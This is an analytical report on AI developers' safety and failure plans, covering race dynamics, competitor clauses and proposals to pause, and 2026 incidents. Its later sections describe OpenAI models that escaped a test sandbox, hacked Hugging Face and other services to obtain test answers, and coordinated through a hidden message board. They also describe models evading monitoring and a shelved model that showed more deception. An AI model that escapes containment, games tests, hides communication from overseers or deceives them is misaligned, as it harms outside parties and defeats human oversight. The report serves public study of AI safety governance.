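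The institute collects evidence on several dozen indicators from public documents and a questionnaire it sends to the companies. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas. One reviewer in the July 2025 round found that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling the systems it was trying to build.

The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so it isn't neutral, and letter grades from a small panel are partly subjective. A company would also get little credit for a good plan it kept private. Still, the panel's verdict agrees with the table, and anyone can check it by looking for published plans.

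Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wrote in January 2025 that AI could plausibly match the best human AI researchers within a few years. He could find no public plan with enough detail for that case, so he sketched one. It requires, at a minimum, that nobody can steal the most advanced models and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming, or pursuing other goals while pretending to be aligned.

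To get there, he wanted developers to keep building models whose written reasoning is readable and reflects what they are actually doing. Monitors could then check it for bad intentions. He wanted control measures as a backup in case the written reasoning stopped being reliable.

Hobbhahn's sketch supplies some missing details, but it mostly concerns getting through the next stage safely. It also assumes that governments won't act in time, so much depends on the companies. Catching a scheming model helps only if its developer then stops using it, and a company in a close race might patch the visible problem and keep using the model. Companies therefore have to decide beforehand what they will give up if a trigger, such as the discovery of scheming, is met.

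In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI, based his analysis on how willing governments and AI companies would be to act on the risk. He described five situations, ranging from the world slowing AI development together to a leading company barely trying to make its AI safe. He gave the best response to each, labelling these Plans A to E. He also estimated how likely each situation was, and how likely misaligned AI was to take over in each.

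| Plan | Situation | Chance of the situation | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows a long slowdown | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government helps secure a lead of one to three years to spend on safety | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of some months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | The leading company isn't willing to, but a small group inside it works on the risk | 45% | 45% |
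| E | Hardly anyone at the leading company works on it | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying each risk by the chance of its situation and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38 per cent. More than half of that comes from Plan D, the situation he considered most likely. If every company in that situation behaved like the one in Plan C, the total would fall by about 11 percentage points, without any new technique or government help.

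These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and other experts would put the risk far lower or higher. A company also couldn't necessarily reduce its risk just by becoming more willing to slow down, since a developer with no lead has no extra time for safety work. But the comparison between the rows is more useful than the totals. Greenblatt expects the same alignment problem to be several times more dangerous in a company that won't slow down for it. A company's willingness to stop is therefore an important part of its safety plan, and the published documents leave that part the most uncertain.

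### Whether a detailed plan would be guesswork

Anthropic says it can't yet be very specific about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It used to publish lists of required controls for future models, but found them too rigid and now prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. OpenAI thinks safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complicated behaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

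Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The July revision dealt with a case that the earlier wording had left unclear, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. Reasonable people could decide otherwise, and hardly anyone would have thought of the question in 2023.

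Measuring what a model can do is also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the threshold it was then using for AI research, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. That is a decent approach when it's unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company didn't wait to be sure the report was required.

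A detailed plan could even do harm if people believed it, as Alyeska's spill plan probably did. If an AI developer published a precise procedure for containing a superhuman model without evidence that it would work, that procedure would also be a fantasy document. By that standard, Google DeepMind's admission that it is still researching its answer is better than a confident plan with no evidence behind it.

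The reply is a good reason not to fix the exact tests and safeguards years ahead, but those are only part of a failure plan. A company can already decide who can order a halt, who takes over if that person's own strategy has failed, how many months of costs to keep in reserve, and whom to tell, because none of this depends on how a future model works. It can also rehearse a halt with its current models, and would probably learn which customers, contracts and internal tools make stopping difficult.

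A developer can partly settle even the trigger in advance. It could commit to holding a formal review, with outsiders present, if a serious fault such as deception reappeared in two successive models after the developer thought it had fixed the problem. The threshold of two is arbitrary, and the review might conclude that the method was still sound. But the company would at least have to consider whether the method was at fault, instead of treating each bad model as a separate accident.

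British regulators already handle uncertainty by asking small banks for an exit analysis in ordinary times and a detailed plan only once closure is a real prospect. An AI developer could write a similar analysis now and choose safeguards once it knows what kind of model it has.

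## What AI developers say they will do if a rival gets ahead

A developer that halts to fix its alignment method loses ground to every rival that keeps going. It can also fall behind without halting if another company has better researchers or more computing power. Developers have published much less about falling behind than about dangerous models. Most of what they have published about falling behind concerns how far they could relax their own safeguards because of a rival's behaviour.

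### A model of the race

A short mathematical model shows why a careful developer worries about careless ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu). Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

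score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9 and B chooses 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. B wins despite being less capable, because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A could have won by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, but B could then have cut its own safety further. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, the point where neither team can gain by changing its safety level.

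That point depends on how much each team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one always wins, and up to a maximum of 1:

winner's safety = gap in capability ÷ e

The gap in the example is 0.3. With e = 1, A's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With e = 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.6, and the chance is 40 per cent. B could still overtake A by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which would give B an expected payoff of 0.3. But B's expected payoff from letting A win is also 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B gains nothing by overtaking.

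Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every column, more teams make the race more dangerous. In the first column, this is because each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness seems less likely to matter. But a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

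More surprisingly, information about teams' abilities also raises the risk. A leader who can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would put it in front. Both results have exceptions. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own abilities, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

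The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that precautions always slow a team down. Real developers release models every few months, several are near the front at once, and a company in third place could cause a disaster too. But the model does show that a plan for falling behind could usefully change the number of teams and how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

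### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI warned that a race in the late stages of AGI development could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

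OpenAI's commitment to stop competing and assist a rival is the closest thing to a plan for losing that any AI developer has published. It includes an action and a suggested trigger, which would be met while OpenAI still had researchers and computers worth offering. In the race model, carrying it out would remove one team and lower enmity.

The Charter's condition for assisting a rival would be hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's chances from outside, when the rival's best model may be unreleased. It would also have to agree that the rival was careful and had good values, which would be difficult after years of competing with it for staff and customers. The Charter doesn't specify who would make this judgement or what assisting would mean for OpenAI's investors. Investors were a minor concern in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit, but are a major one now.

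*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, is a new statement of what OpenAI stands for, and it omits the promise. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so a reader who found both documents could not tell whether the promise still held. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring agreement with California's attorney general includes terms on publishing the Charter. An official can easily check whether the Charter is published, but it is harder to check whether OpenAI would keep the promise, because the company itself judges whether any rival qualifies.

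There is a reasonable argument for dropping the promise. If the second-placed company joins the first, one organisation will have most of the talent and computing power, and Altman's principles begin with the danger of concentrating power in few hands. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, also says that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The Charter, by contrast, treated competition in the late stages of development mainly as a threat to safety. OpenAI may have changed its mind for good reasons, but it has not replaced the promise with another plan for what to do if a rival gets ahead.

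### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with the same kind of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

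These conditions are fairly strict. The duty to announce the change is the most useful, because outsiders would at least know that standards had slipped. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's would require very little if the rival had released a dangerous model with hardly any protection. OpenAI would then depend mostly on its own judgement that the overall risk hadn't risen much, and that judgement becomes easier to make as other companies make the world more dangerous.

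Google DeepMind's competitor clause is vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It gave no criteria for deciding whether too few had done so.

Meta's framework of February 2025 in effect contains a competitor clause, although it doesn't look like one. The framework applies when a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once a rival has released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer meets that condition. The rule makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can use another. But the first careless release could loosen the rules for everyone who comes later.

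### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic started with the strictest position. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

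The October 2024 version widened the exception so that it no longer required an emergency. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would add little to that risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and the main text still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

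In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic fears a situation in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace. It concedes in the current version that this "has not yet arisen", but it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

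Over these three versions, consideration of rivals grew from a narrow emergency exception into a central part of the policy. Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it does so while the risk across the industry is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

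### Three scenarios, none of them from behind

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, lists what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. Two of them depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

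In the first scenario, Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it concludes that it no longer has a significant lead.

This is a real commitment to use a lead for safety, and it resembles the situation in which Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 20 rather than 45 per cent. But the delay ends when either the model is safe or a rival catches up, and if a rival catches up first, Anthropic would be free to resume with the safety work unfinished. The commitment also depends on "clear evidence" that no rival is close, which may hardly ever exist because rivals keep their best models private for months.

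In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delaying until it can. The commitment no longer applies if even one of those competitors is careless. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about who sets the pace, but it gives the least responsible company considerable influence over the others.

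The third scenario is broader, and the commitment is weaker. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that significantly improves on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

None of the three scenarios is about Anthropic being behind. If a careful rival built a highly capable model first, the second scenario would determine how safe Anthropic's own model had to be, but not whether Anthropic should keep racing, offer help or do something else. If a careless rival got there first, no commitment in the appendix would require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic would still have to publish its Risk Reports, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

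A footnote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) comes closer to the subject. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to copy them. He writes that this works best for the leading company but still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So Anthropic would presumably carry on from second place and try to set an example. That is a reason to stay in business, but it doesn't settle what the company would have to change.

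### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic mainly defends the rewrite by arguing that AI risk is a collective action problem, in which developers who each act sensibly on their own can produce a result none of them wants. In the race model, a team that raises its safety level alone is more likely to lose, and only the winner's level matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

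The argument that one company's stopping would remove little risk is sound as far as it goes, but every developer can use it. Suppose five companies independently add a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe each. The total risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14.1 per cent. If one stops, the other four still leave a risk of about 11.5 per cent, so each company can truthfully say that stopping would remove less than 3 percentage points. If all five go ahead for this reason, the risk stays at 14.1 per cent. The same calculation shows that one company's stopping would still reduce the risk, unless the others sped up to take its place.

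Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and defended the new policy, gave another reason. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, the people who judge whether a model has crossed it have a strong incentive to find that it hasn't. A milder consequence could produce more honest assessments. This is a serious point, because these assessments already require a lot of judgement. But the new policy creates a similar incentive. Its two commitments to delay apply only if the company finds good evidence that none of its competitors is close or that all of them are safe, so its staff may not look very hard for that evidence.

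Critics were more concerned about whether the change made Anthropic's other promises less trustworthy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, treated it as a matter of trust. Outsiders had given Anthropic credit for a commitment that was supposed to hold when it became difficult to keep, and the company removed it before it had ever forced a halt. Anyone reading the new commitments has to consider that Anthropic may rewrite those too.

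GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, shared the concern about trust and worried that other developers would follow Anthropic's example. The Future of Life Institute says several have since weakened their pledges, but it is hard to know how much of this was imitation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had competitor clauses a year before Anthropic's rewrite, and all of these companies face the same pressure. Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI earlier, since OpenAI's 2025 clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 footnote.

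GovAI also made the best case for the change, that it is more honest. If Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals carried on, the old promise misled the people who relied on it. A government has less reason to write a law if it believes companies will halt by themselves, and it can start preparing if it knows they won't. Alaska's fishermen would similarly have been better off with an oil company that admitted it couldn't protect their beaches.

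Anthropic could have been honest about the limits of its promise without giving up so much of it, though. It could have promised to halt for a fixed period, such as three months, whatever its rivals did, and published an estimate of what it would lose by halting. A limited promise that the company can keep would be worth more than an unlimited one that it can't, and possibly more than a statement that it would strongly consider pausing.

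### Proposals to slow down together

If no developer will stop alone, they could agree to stop together. In the first half of 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that market leaders rarely offer to stop developing their most lucrative products. However, Anthropic gives up nothing by making the offer until the others accept it.

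In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down instead of stopping. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment research, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

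1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company offered the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with its evaluators. Evaluators inside each company could confirm to the others that the company was keeping an agreement, which matters because no developer will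 slow down for long on a rival's word.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing frontier development in general. Anthropic also took some first steps on its own. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh puts that delay at six weeks or more, from November to January.

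In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticises the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even over six more generations of models, a number he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic accurately calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. Its main value is probably as practice for a failure plan, since the company will find out which of its projects depend on having the newest model immediately.

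The two essays also leave Anthropic's position on a full pause unclear. The institute expected the company to pause if others did, but Amodei writes that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both essays could be right if Anthropic would join a pause that it doesn't expect and wouldn't recommend. A rival would want to know if that is Anthropic's position before deciding whether to accept the offer.

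OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

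OpenAI suggests measuring how capable a model is by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is about 4. A better model that gives it a one-in-three chance scores about 3. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, so it could work as a trigger. But it depends on the choice of text, and a developer can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity much. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to express as a score.

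Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is also a little at odds with OpenAI's other plans. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, but also listed building an automated AI researcher as part of its first main goal. Amodei's speed limit would slow down that kind of work.

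| Proposal | What its author does alone | What waits for others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, 2026 | Nothing yet | A verified slowdown or pause |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Admits outside evaluators | Common standards, limits on the rate of progress, global agreements |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Waits 14 days before using a new model to improve AI, delays one training run | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the other four principles as law |
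| OpenAI, November 2026 | States that it would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of it | The limits, the measure, checks and penalties |

OpenAI temporarily halted training of its most capable models in September, and cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for shared rules. Neither company's proposal covers what that company would do if a major rival refused to join.

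A slowdown that applies equally to all companies tends to preserve their order, which favours the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei lists as an advantage of his plan that developers could gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. His worries may still be sincere, and no agreement would work without the leader. But companies further back have less reason to accept limits that keep them there, unless someone without a stake in the order sets those limits.

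### What competition law allows

American competition law is another obstacle to developers slowing down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are one of these kinds, and Felstead argues that a pause could count as such an agreement because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

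The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses by itself runs little risk because it has made no agreement with its rivals. The riskiest arrangement is a formal pact in which each developer promises to stop when a model fails a dangerous-capability test. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed an intermediate option in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

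Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might see AI differently, since most victims of a catastrophe would be people who never bought the product. Few company lawyers would want to test this, because a losing company must pay three times the damages, and states can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

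On 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow legal waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They allege that paying subscribers would get worse products, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*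 (Scripps News, 2026).

Whatever the courts decide, the case will discourage companies from discussing such plans openly, much as the General Motors memo discouraged engineers from writing down the cost of a fuel fire. But the law may allow more cooperation than the companies suggest. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it to a panel of contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

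Europe offers no easier route. Constantin reports that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and informally protects standards agreed between competitors only when they concern sustainability. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could clarify how they would treat a pause. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The statute would also bind a rival that refused to join a voluntary pause, at least if that rival were American.

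A developer can decide on its own how it would respond to falling behind a rival, without a waiver or a statute. It could choose a trigger, such as a rival staying six months ahead on a fixed set of tests, and name the directors who would then decide whether to keep competing. It could also set aside money to move researchers from building larger models to studying safety. Parts of the plan would have to stay private, since a rival could exploit them. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and assist the leader might now need a lawyer's approval, but a company that has fallen behind can still publish its safety research for the leader to use.

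## What happened when the plans were needed in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, two OpenAI models attacked another company, and people outside OpenAI began asking whether it would follow that rule. Some of them had argued with OpenAI earlier that year about a less strict rule.

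### A disputed safeguard

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's High level for cyberattacks. A High rating calls for several protections, including one meant to catch a model deceiving or working against staff when the company uses it heavily for its own research. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that critics said OpenAI had left this protection out. OpenAI replied that it was required only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

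OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly. But it also judged whether the model was autonomous enough for the rule to apply, so its critics could not settle whether it did. The models in the July attack reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had warned of the problem in February, then asked where the safeguards were.

### The attack on Hugging Face

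The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. During a cybersecurity test, they got out of a closed environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to get the answers to the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

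OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Its staff later told a security conference that the AI agents had been working together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and the training runs it thought riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

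Two employees had pointed to this weakness months earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which they told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Theories of organisational silence don't explain this, because the employees spoke up and the executives ignored them to meet a deadline.

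OpenAI disclosed the attack in the third week of July. Within days, several safety advocates told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt. Johnson agreed but thought this could be disputed, because one version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack might not have involved the most severe flaws.

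OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. In August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. It deactivated the unreleased model, which would have been the harder case for its halt rule.

OpenAI's models had attacked a company without being told to, and OpenAI had not noticed. People arguing over severity levels overlooked these simpler facts. Neither was a reason to stop under the halt rule, because the rule depends on what a model can do.

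### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Even so, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers right after the incident, wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

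On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level and that the company could not rule this out. Astra was not involved in the July attack. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

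Work that met the requirements could continue, so OpenAI was halting individual activities, although its framework refers to halting development. OpenAI could defend this under a literal reading of the clause, since it was specifying safeguards in the same announcement. But on that reading, a model can reach the Critical level without its development ever stopping completely.

The pause became public on 18 August, when OpenAI also announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Many jobs involving Astra were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI was already describing the two weeks as past, so the pause must have begun by 4 August. That was before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra, so the written trigger can't have caused the pause.

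OpenAI gave more than one reason for slowing down. It told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had made the new safeguards more urgent but had not directly prompted them. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

The new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent extra computing power. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI should now react to a similar attack in about an hour, compared with a week in July.

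On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. This was three weeks after the finding about Astra and ten days after OpenAI told the public that the run was on hold. It was still holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, when the run had been going for four days, OpenAI publicly confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the rating that calls for a halt, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

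### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI did have evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It built tests based on the hardest tasks in the July test, giving each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, took that chance in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

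A perfect score on a test modelled on the last accident is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a different accident, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. As a fallback in case alignment failed, OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra's written reasoning and actions after release and stop anything that looked unauthorised. But in its safety overview, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring when testers told them to. It had seen no sign that they concealed reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and thought the danger might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

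OpenAI attached restrictions to the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Few companies would choose to sell a product with that drawback, so the warning suggests that OpenAI accepted some commercial harm.

### A shelved model and a new set of rules

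OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September. On the 28th it published its guidelines on safety cases for training, which 卜 describes in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team must argue in writing that the run is safe, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team must respond to it.

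The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically. There must also be a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Leaders in charge of a run are held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

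These rules address what went wrong before July. An employee who doubts that the monitoring is adequate can now formally record the doubt, and the people running the project must answer. Any one executive with a veto can also make OpenAI give up a deadline, without the support of a majority of its leaders. But only OpenAI executives hold vetoes, and OpenAI was still putting the rules into practice when it published them.

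The same day, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

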